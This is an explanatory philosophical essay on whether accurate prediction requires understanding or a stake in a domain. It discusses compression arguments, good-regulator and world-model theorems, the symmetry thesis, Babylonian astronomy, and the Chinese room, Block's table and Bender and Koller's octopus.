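# Whether Accurate Prediction of a Domain Requires Understanding It or Having a Stake in It

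## What prediction, understanding, stake and participation mean

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what follows from the fact that people and machines often forecast a domain well. Some hold that a good forecaster must understand the domain. Others hold that accuracy doesn't require understanding, and still others that understanding a domain requires having a stake in it. The dispute is older than present-day AI, but neural networks have provided many new cases. A predictive model, in the broad sense used here, is anything that turns information about a domain into a claim about what an observer will find there, such as a table, a formula, a neural network or a person.

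*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two such models, which both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite list of observed distances, for one second, two seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared; for two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. On an imaginary test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. EQUATION does worse because it ignores air friction, which affected the distances recorded in LOOK-UP's list.

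Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all of these facts but disagree about whether the table or the formula better understands falling. Dr Benchmark treats the score as understanding, or part of it, and ranks the table higher. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence at best, looks at how each system works inside, and ranks the formula higher because it captures something about the process that produced the data. More test drops would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what "understanding" means.

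Real researchers are similarly divided. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing. Of these, 51% agreed that a model that learns from text alone could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% did not. The question did not specify what would count as nontrivial, so some of the disagreement may well have been about the meaning of "understand".

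### Accounts of understanding

On a model-based account, understanding a domain means having an internal representation of how its parts depend on one another. EQUATION contains such a dependence explicitly, since its formula makes distance grow with the square of time and includes g as a separate quantity. In LOOK-UP the same relation is at best implicit in a column of numbers. Researchers who look for such representations in neural networks call them world models, meaning internal representations that preserve the structure of a domain and also guide the system's behaviour. The requirement that they guide behaviour matters because a person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation even though she always misapplies it, and few people would then say she understands it. Model-based accounts also have to specify which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting them are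 often indirect and sometimes unreliable.

An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. One precursor is Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so someone understands "bottle" if she can use the word properly in different contexts. The philosopher James Woodward proposes that understanding a system with interacting parts means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, that is, to tell how a change in one element would or would not change the others.

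An ability theorist who cares about unfamiliar cases will agree with Dr Decode that the formula understands more than the table, and disagree only about why. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. But ability-based accounts face the problem that a finite run of right answers never settles which ability produced them. Success with drops in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

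EQUATION is also, strictly speaking, false of anything that falls through air. Whether that counts against it depends on whether the representations that make up understanding have to be true, which philosophers dispute. Those who think they need not be true point to frictionless planes and ideally rational agents, which help scientists understand real ones. Their opponents reply that the inaccurate part of a helpful idealisation is not what makes it helpful.

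Either account can add further conditions, such as one on causal history, which requires the representation or ability to have come about through the right kind of contact with its target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, from many conversations. The system has never met another patient, Alex B., but she resembles Alex so closely that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since its internal state and performance are the same in both cases. LOOK-UP partly meets this condition if its entries are real measurements, but those measurements connect it to particular objects in particular places and hardly to gravity.

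The other condition concerns experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The girl knows the word but presumably has not had the experience. This condition does not distinguish the table from the formula, since presumably neither has experiences. It has more appeal when the target is another person's grief or fear. Even then, experience may be only the usual way to acquire the right representation, not part of the understanding itself, and Chen and colleagues find this weaker role more plausible.

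### Grades of accuracy

A score of 83% means little without knowing where the test cases came from. The least demanding standard is accuracy on similar data, which means success on new cases from the same source as the training cases. If someone filled LOOK-UP with measurements of one ball in one hall, another two-second drop of that ball in that hall would be such a case. The table will predict it very well, probably better than the formula.

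Accuracy on shifted data means accuracy on cases from a different source, or from a part of the domain that was not in the model's training data. The table fails for falls timed to the half-second, and the formula can also fail. For a fall of 20 seconds it gives 1,960 metres, roughly twice what a skydiver covers in that time, because it ignores air resistance, which soon holds the diver to a nearly constant speed.

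Accuracy under intervention is success in predicting what happens when someone changes part of the system. Suppose someone pumps the air out of the hall. Every entry in the table that friction had shortened is now too small, and the table gives no way to correct it. The formula now gets right the 24% of cases it missed before. It was less accurate than the table and is now more accurate, although neither has changed.

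Language models show how a high score on similar data can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. In one example, the argument is that people with a felony conviction should be allowed to vote, since a car theft at 17 should not bar anyone from full citizenship for life. The model must choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. One research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. BERT is an old model, and its failure does not show how later ones behave, but it does show that a near-human score on similar data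 can rest on a cue unrelated to the argument. Mitchell and Krakauer add that very large models might find cues too subtle for any human test designer to notice. If so, high scores would be hard to interpret as evidence for or against understanding.

### Explanation and prediction since 1948

Philosophers of science argued over a closely related question long before language models existed. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that explaining an event means deducing a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular conditions. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Both the drop and the rise can be deduced from the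 laws of thermal expansion together with the facts about this thermometer.

Anyone who already had those premises could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only pragmatically. An explanation starts with a known event and supplies the premises afterwards, while a prediction starts with the premises. They thought this predictive force gave explanation its importance in science, because general laws let people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them.

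Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, divides this "symmetry thesis" into two claims, one of which is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven attacked that claim in 1959, arguing that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without predicting what will evolve. His other example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that strikes only people whose latent infection has gone untreated. He argued that the infection explains the paresis, even though only about 25% of people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that he will not. Hempel replied that untreated syphilis does not by itself explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. Salmon thinks the paresis case counts against the thesis when it is extended to statistical explanations, but not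 against the deductive version, in which the conclusion follows from the premises and so could have been predicted from them.

Scriven's cases are explanations that do not predict. Whether accurate prediction requires understanding depends more on the converse claim, that every sound scientific prediction is also an explanation. This claim has held up less well. A sharp fall in a barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Forcing the needle down by hand does not produce a storm, so the barometer predicts accurately on similar data but is useless for predicting the effects of such an intervention. Sailors before Newton predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing of any causal connection between the moon and the tides. Hempel himself came to regard this half of the thesis as an open question.

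*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (Douglas, 2009) says that most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas does not want to revive it, but she thinks philosophers went too far when they stopped discussing prediction and explanation together. She proposes that explanation is a cognitive tool for generating new predictions. This makes the tie between the two practical, rather than logical as Hempel and Oppenheim had claimed, and it allows for cases like the barometer, which predicts storms without explaining them.

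### Stake and participation

Having a stake in a domain means being affected by what happens in it, in one of three ways. A weather forecaster whose bonus depends on her hit rate is rewarded for accuracy, but she may not care whether it rains. A father watching over his child's fever cares about the outcome. He acts in response to how the fever develops, and if he expects a bad night, he hopes to be wrong. A climber who must judge whether a snow slope will hold depends on the outcome for her survival.

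A person can have one kind of stake without another, and two kinds can conflict. A football supporter who has bet against his own team will be rewarded if it loses but wants it to win. A passenger asleep below deck depends on the state of the hull without thinking about it. The claim that there is no understanding without a stake is therefore several claims, one for each kind of stake. A finding that bonuses sharpen forecasts, for instance, would not show whether caring about the outcome does.

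Caring also differs from representing that other people care. An undertaker may know in detail what moves the bereaved without grieving himself. Having a stake in something also differs from having experienced it, since someone who has tasted strawberries may have nothing to gain or lose from them.

A participant acts within a practice and treats its rules as reasons for acting and for criticising others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted participants with outside observers, who record and predict what participants do without treating those rules as reasons.

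### What "requires" can mean

The sentence "accurate prediction requires understanding" has three readings, and an argument that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The claim that accurate prediction requires understanding may be a claim about definitions. If understanding something just means predicting it accurately, an accurate predictor without understanding is impossible, and no experiment could find one. Dr Benchmark comes close to this view when he judges understanding by the score alone. Thought experiments are the natural way to challenge it. The best known are John Searle's room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages from a rule book, and Ned Block's system of look-up tables that mimics intelligence. A defender can also adopt a stricter standard of accuracy and define understanding as success under intervention rather than success on similar data,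 which would exclude LOOK-UP.

The claim may instead be that understanding is the only practical route to accuracy. A table of distances for one ball in one hall needs a few dozen rows. But suppose that the distance depends on five quantities (time, mass, cross-section, air density and some measure of shape) and that the table divides each into a hundred steps. It then needs 100⁵ rows, or ten billion, and somebody has to measure every one. A formula with a term for air resistance covers the same cases in one line. This is a reason to expect accurate predictors of large domains to represent structure, but it is not a proof, because a predictor can succeed without either memorising everything or understanding the domain. BERT did so for a while by relying on a simple cue. How often learners find such cues is an empirical question, and the answer can vary with the learner, the data and the level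 of accuracy required.

On the weakest reading, accuracy is good evidence of understanding. Suppose that nine in ten students who understand mechanics pass an exam, and that one in ten of those who only crammed also pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a student understands by nine. If the crammers pass just as often, a pass leaves those odds unchanged. A single accurate predictor that lacks understanding would refute the claim that understanding is the only route to accuracy, but it would barely weaken the claim that accuracy is good evidence, which depends on how common such predictors are among those being tested.

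That proportion may differ between machines and people. Chen and colleagues use the example of the American bar exam. A law graduate's high score is evidence of legal understanding partly because people who score well usually have related experience and can apply what they know to unfamiliar cases. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam measures in humans. Scores are also weaker evidence when developers optimise a system for the test.

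## The view that accurate prediction brings understanding with it

Some researchers think that nothing can predict a rich domain very well without coming to understand it. They usually argue that good predictions make short descriptions of the data possible, and that a short description has to exploit the structure of whatever produced the data. Others have tried to prove a similar result about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to pursue goals. Both groups claim that a predictor or agent without a model of its domain would fail, and neither treats this as true by definition.

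### Prediction as compression

Suppose one person wants to send another a weather diary in as few binary digits (bits) as possible. Both have the same predictor, which gives a probability for each possible next word. If it gives "rain" a probability of 1/2, "snow" 1/4, and "hail" and "fog" 1/8 each, the sender can use the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code begins with another, so the receiver can tell where each word ends. A word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for "rain" and 3 bits for "hail". When the probabilities are not powers of two, coding many words together can bring the average number of bits per word as close as desired to the average of −log₂ p.

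A sender with no predictor, who treats all the words in a vocabulary of 32,768 as equally likely, needs 15 bits per word, or 15,000 bits for a 1,000-word text. A predictor that gives a probability of 1/8 to each word that comes next reduces this to 3,000 bits, and one that gives 1/2 reduces it to 1,000. Overconfidence lengthens the code, because a word that the predictor had given a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits when it turns up. Developers train language models by adjusting them to reduce the average of −log p over the words of a huge text, so in effect they are looking for a short code, whether or not anyone uses it to store a file.

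The receiver needs the predictor too, so a fair count includes its length. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the standard formula for the total, which is the length of the model plus the sum of −log₂ p over the data. Suppose that each distance in the table for falling objects takes 10 bits to write down, that the formula for falling objects takes 300 bits to state, and that correcting its error takes 3 bits per measurement. For 20 measurements, the table needs 200 bits and the formula 360, so the table is the shorter description. For 10,000 measurements, the table needs 100,000 bits and the formula 30,300, so the formula is shorter even though it leaves out air resistance and is wrong about nearly every drop.

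Even a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers can compress text well by this accounting, because the sender never has to transmit those numbers. Sender and receiver can start with identical untrained networks and the same training program, then train their own copies on the text so far after each word. Only the program and the coded words count towards the total, so the total stays small if the network learns quickly.

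A short description of data is evidence of a real regularity, partly because there are so few short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than one in 500 of them can have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Random data therefore almost never compress by much, and a large reduction in length is strong evidence of some regularity. Ruffini defines the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program of a few lines prints a million digits of pi, even though they look random to anyone who only counts how often each digit occurs.

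No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, so a real predictor finds only a fairly short description of its data, and the regularity it uses may not reflect the causes of what it predicts. Barometer readings, for example, help compress a record of storms but don't show what causes the storms.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats compression as part of understanding. He says a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to the target, and supports reliable predictions. His test for a real regularity, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, requires a description that is shorter than a complete list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. A system that has only memorised its data lacks this kind of understanding, and other systems have it to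 varying degrees.

Freeborn calls the account deliberately thin. He thinks that neural networks often satisfy it in limited respects, but that their understanding is "fractured", with competence spread over many fragments that work only locally. With one input, a common type of network can only draw curves made of straight segments. Trained on falls of up to three seconds in a vacuum, it could follow the true curve closely with many short segments, and so compress the data without finding the square law. After the last segment, its line continues straight. If that line has the slope of the true curve at three seconds, the network will predict 132 metres for a six-second fall, where the formula gives 176.

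A perfect fit to the training data, however, may involve no compression. Freeborn cites 2017 experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels. The same networks generalised well when trained on real labels. So only success on new data can support the compression argument.

### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, illustrated the argument with a detective novel in March 2023. He was talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's article *AI Opener* (2023) dates the recording to the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name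 the culprit, and the text stops just before the name. Sutskever argues that predicting the name more accurately requires understanding the book better.

He concludes more generally from this that although the statistics of text look superficial, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress them really well. He describes text as a projection of the world, and argues that a more accurate predictor recovers more of what lies behind it. As evidence, he cites a small network that researchers at OpenAI trained before GPT-1 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit inside it that tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had programmed this distinction into the network, but it helps to predict the next character.

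Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. He said that people's thoughts and feelings help produce what they write, so a good enough predictor of their writing could infer those thoughts and feelings too. He added that it could even predict what an exceptionally wise person would do, though no such person had contributed to its data. This last claim is about accuracy on data that differ from the training data, and it follows only if the network has learned how character produces behaviour, rather than how existing people tend to write.

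The culprit's name in a detective novel is hard to predict without reasoning, but getting it right improves a predictor's score very little. With eight equally likely suspects, the name takes 3 bits to encode. For a reader who has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 15/16, it takes about 0.1 bits, or 2.9 fewer. If the novel has 80,000 words at an average of 3 bits each, the whole text takes 240,000 bits. A predictor that never solves a murder therefore does worse by about one part in 80,000, which nobody would notice in an average score. Sutskever can reply that once a network has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, further improvement has to come from things like plots, and that small improvements add up over millions of books. This seems right, but his argument is then about extremely accurate predictors, and it gives much less reason to credit a merely good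 one with understanding.

A predictor may also be able to name the culprit without following the clues. Crime writers like to pick someone who seems harmless in the early chapters, and a predictor that had noticed only this habit might give the right name a probability of 1/2, which would save 2 of the 3 bits. For a famous novel, the training data may include a review that gives the ending away. A better test would be to take an unpublished story, change one clue so that it points to someone else, and see whether the predicted name changes too.

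Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Turing Award, makes the same inference in fewer steps. "To predict the next word you have to understand the sentences," he says in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* he compares this with a person halfway through writing a sentence. In his view, choosing the next word draws on more or less everything the writer has ever learned, even though it might look like mere auto-complete.

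Hinton tested GPT-4 with a riddle for CBS News. The rooms of his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, and that the colours might not match once the yellow underneath had faded. Hinton concluded that it "definitely" understands. The riddle asks how an action would change an outcome, which is the kind of question that matters in Woodward's ability-based account, but a single correct answer is weak evidence of that ability.

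Sutskever later said in Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He did not withdraw the claim about the novel. But if understanding is what lets a predictor handle unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, then a system that predicts text very well and generalises poorly understands less than its predictions suggest.

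### Every good regulator

A mathematical proof would be more secure than an analogy with a novel, and Roger Conant and Ross Ashby offered one for regulators in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. They concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

Later authors agree that the proof establishes less than the title claims. According to Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the more basic objection that Conant and Ashby prove only, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby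 then count this fixed pattern of responses as a model. But a regulator that does the same thing in every state also has a fixed pattern, and it needs no knowledge of the system.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. In their setup, an agent's internal states determine its actions and change with its sensory input, and the environment changes in response to those actions. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states of the agent and environment, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

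Suppose that, within this group of states, a thermostat is "on" only at room temperatures from 19 °C to 22 °C and "off" only at temperatures from 22 °C to 25 °C. An observer can then interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 °C and 22 °C. When the thermostat switches, the attributed belief always changes in a way that a careful reasoner could endorse. The thermostat and the room never leave the group, so the new temperature must be one that occurs with the thermostat's new state. Virgo and colleagues prove, without the extra assumptions of the 1970 theorem, that every good regulator in their sense can be interpreted this way.

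However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer applying the theorem may credit it with a belief about the door that never changes, whatever the door does. When a detective questions witnesses and rules out suspects, the beliefs that the theorem attributes to him follow the progress of the case. Virgo and colleagues accept both as good regulators with models, and they stress that the observer supplies part of the model by choosing where the agent ends, what its goal is and how the agent achieves it. The patterns in the system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible are real, but several interpretations may fit them. The repaired theorem therefore can't show that a good regulator understands anything, at least on a model-based account.

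Ruffini returns to compression, defining a regulator as good if the output of the world it regulates has a shorter description with the regulator running than with it switched off. He also measures how much shorter the description of the world becomes for someone who already has the regulator, and treats this shared information as the regulator's model. His theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of a given combination of world and regulator, and the limit halves for every bit by which the shared information falls short of the reduction in the output's description length. If the reduction is 30 bits and the shared information 20, the limit shrinks by a factor of about 1,000. Ruffini assumes from the start that shorter programs are more probable, so the result makes regulators without models unlikely rather than impossible. An off switch is one such regulator, since it makes a noisy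 machine's output perfectly simple but contains almost no information about how the machine works.

### Agents that stay competent when things change

Neither the doorstop nor the off switch would do well if its task changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a stronger theorem that starts from an agent that copes with changes in its environment. In their setup, the environment consists of variables that influence one another. The agent sees some of them and makes a decision, which earns it a score but does not affect the environment. This covers forecasting, since a forecast is a decision and its accuracy can be the score.

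They then consider an agent that is told how someone has intervened on its environment. Each intervention sets or transforms a single variable without regard to the others, or does so with some chosen probability. They prove that if the agent's decisions remain the best possible under every such intervention, an onlooker can work out from those decisions alone which variables causally influence which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects the score. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which changes to the environment can change the best decision. The exceptions are tasks in which several quantities happen to balance exactly.

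For example, a forecaster has to say "ice" or "no ice" about a road where the probability of ice on an ordinary winter night is 0.7. If the council sends out a gritting lorry with probability q, and grit always prevents ice, the probability of ice falls to 0.7 × (1 − q). The forecaster knows q but not whether the lorry came, so her best forecast changes from "ice" to "no ice" when q rises above 2/7, or about 0.29. Someone who knows only the value of q at which her forecast changes can reconstruct the 0.7.

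Suppose next that the council fells the trees beside the road, and that her forecasts now change at q = 1/6, which corresponds to a probability of ice of 0.6. Her forecasts then imply that felling the trees makes ice less likely, though nobody has asked her about trees. Richens and Everitt combine many such interventions to recover the whole network of causes.

Richens and Everitt also show that an agent that always comes close to the best possible score has a causal model that is approximately right. When the shortfall is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions under every such intervention. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If she can judge their risks well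 without first experimenting on them, she must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

Richens and Everitt point out that the agent in the theorem makes only one decision, yet the reconstruction yields relations among all the variables that affect its score, including some the agent never observes. It is not obvious in advance that one decision could carry so much information. The theorem may still look circular, because it assumes an agent that handles interventions well, and a causal model specifies what follows from each intervention.

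But the assumption is extremely demanding, and the theorem does not cover someone who forecasts storms from a barometer. Having plenty of data is not enough either, because passive observation often leaves the direction of causation open. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model, though they do not prove how much it would have to contain. They write that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", and by understanding they mean learning a causal model.

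### Agents that reach many goals

In their 2025 theorem, Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They dispute a view they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe its current state. Each action leads from the current state to the next with fixed probabilities, and every state can lead to every other through some series of actions. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of ordered steps, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer a choice. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a long series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.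 To choose well, the robot has to determine which option is more likely to succeed.

An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. Theorem 1 says that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each true transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

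For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.105 at goal depth 51 and at most 0.033 at depth 501. At depth 501, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still determines this probability to within 0.1, so even a poor agent has to encode a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough.

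Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by making the agent choose between mutually exclusive goals. In a simplified version of the method, a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent may aim either for the door to open at most 20 times in 50 pulls or for it to open more than 20 times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. The experimenter then repeats the offer with 21, 22 and so on in place of 20. A competent agent switches goals near the number of openings it should expect, so dividing the switching point by 50 estimates the probability that a pull opens the door. Longer series of pulls give finer estimates.

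The theorem allows an agent to be completely ignorant of some rare transitions. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the bound is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself.

The theorem also requires competence on every goal that its proof uses, which few real agents would have. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to reach deeper goals, this error shrank at about the rate the theorem suggests.

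Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Even when such an agent always chooses perfectly, nobody can infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its choices. To pick the better of two levers, for example, the agent only needs to know which one opens the door more often, whether both work nearly every time or hardly ever. On this analysis, the need for a world model comes from planning over several steps.

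### From agents back to forecasters

Theorem 1 does not cover a language model that only predicts the next word, because such a model does not steer anything towards a goal. The 2024 theorem covers forecasters, but only those that stay accurate under a wide range of interventions. An ordinary accuracy score on data similar to a model's training data does not establish either condition. A language model that carries out long tasks for a user is closer to the agents in Theorem 1, though it gets only partial information, through text and files, about the world it acts on.

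Sutskever's argument depends on this hidden part, because he claims that a next-word predictor models the people and events that the text describes. The predictor is already a transition model of text by construction, since it gives the probability of each next word after any text so far. Freeborn thinks that many disputes about language models confuse modelling text with modelling what it describes. He would ask first whether a model understands language, and then whether this gives it any understanding of the world, and he expects the two questions to need different evidence. Theorem 1 can't settle the second question, because it assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot see. Researchers have looked for such hidden structure directly in networks trained on Othello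 games and planetary orbits.

Even where the theorems apply, they prove less than a model-based account of understanding requires. Richens and colleagues recover their world model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. They say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their proof would also apply to an enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history. Like Block's look-up system, that table could always choose correctly without containing anything like a picture of the environment.

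The recovered model also leaves some causal questions open. When two things change together, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

These results may satisfy an ability theorist. An agent that can reach any goal in an environment, or make good decisions however the environment changes, can do most of what Woodward asks for, and the theorems show that such abilities carry information about the structure of the domain. Dr Decode would still want to look inside the agent to check whether that information produces its choices. Neither theorem helps someone who thinks understanding requires the right causal history, since both hold however the agent acquired its abilities.

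## The view that prediction can succeed without understanding

Babylonian astronomers used arithmetic to forecast lunar eclipses. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin contrasted them with thinkers in Ionia, a Greek-speaking region on the coast of modern Turkey. One of these thinkers, Anaximander, thought that the sun and moon were openings in great wheels of fire, and that an eclipse happened when an opening closed. This offered an explanation of eclipses, but nobody could use it to predict the next one. Toulmin concluded that a forecasting technique can work for centuries without a theory behind it, and that a good theory may not improve forecasts. He and June Goodfield returned to the contrast in *The Fabric of the Heavens*. According to Science 2.0's summary of their view, the Babylonians predicted very well but could not explain why their predictions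 worked, while the Greeks wanted explanations and for a long time predicted rather badly.

Rochberg (2018), in *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy*, describes two of the late Babylonian schemes for calculating how far a planet moves along the zodiac between one event, such as its first appearance after a period of invisibility, and the next event of the same kind. Neither scheme simulates a body moving through space. In system A, the distance depends on where the planet is. With invented numbers, a planet might advance 30° between appearances in a slow zone of the zodiac and 36° in a fast zone, so one that appears at 10° in the slow zone will next appear at 40° and then at 70°. In system B, the distance depends only on the line of the table, and might go 30°, 32°, 34°, 36°, 38°, and then back down by the same steps.

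Rochberg still counts this as modelling, because the numbers refer to real events and the schemes made the planets' behaviour intelligible as well as predictable. Historians remain divided over whether Babylonian astronomy was theoretical or only fitted numbers to observations, according to Steele (2025) in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*. *Beyond Obsolescence*, a paper at the ESHS/HSS Annual Meeting, cites recent studies of the theory underlying the Babylonian texts. It may therefore be safer to contrast arithmetical with geometrical astronomy, as historians usually do according to Jones in *The Adaptation of Babylonian Methods in Greek Numerical Astronomy*. Toulmin's argument can survive this correction, because anyone who could add and subtract could have produced the forecasts from the tables without whatever theory the scribes may have held.

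### The room, the table and the octopus

Babylonian astronomy covered a narrow domain. Philosophers have also imagined systems that succeed at something as open-ended as conversation and still understand nothing.

In 1980, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and copy out others in reply, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he would still not understand Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. The argument is meant to work however sophisticated the rules are. They could keep track of every person and object in a story, as a world model does, and Searle would still see only shapes. He is therefore arguing against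 both the view that good answers are enough for understanding and the view that the right internal structure is enough.

The strongest reply is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. The man is only one component, and nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. But his opponents don't have to accept what he reports in English as evidence about the process that produces the Chinese. That process might keep track of who ate the hamburger in a story while Searle has no idea that the story is about food.

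The setting may also distort the intuition. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps to produce a word. A man doing one step per second without breaks would take more than 6,000 years to produce each word. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process as a whole would understand.

Ned Block's machine, from 1981, is harder to defend in this way because it does almost no processing. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each message from a judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block was arguing against the idea, associated with Alan Turing, that a machine is intelligent if a judge can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. His machine passes this test, but all the intelligence belongs to the people who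 wrote the list. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so two systems can behave identically while only one of them is intelligent.

However, no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge types 500 words in the hour, and each word could sensibly have been one of only two. The list would then need replies to 2⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of words from the judge, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of limit in 2007 to defend Turing's test. A machine small enough to exist can't have stored all its answers, so if it keeps passing the test, it must be working them out somehow.

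Block could reply that he needed only a logically possible machine. That answers someone who defines understanding as good performance, but not someone who claims only that good performance requires understanding in practice. But a system that works out its answers could still rely on superficial cues, as BERT did.

The octopus in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment differs from both examples because it eventually fails. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which an extremely intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing which signals follow which. After a while it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus satisfies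 her with an enthusiastic reply that would suit almost any invention. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and that a learner with access only to words cannot recover it. They use an example to predict that this lack of meaning will show in unfamiliar situations. When they gave the bear message from that example to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced no usable advice.

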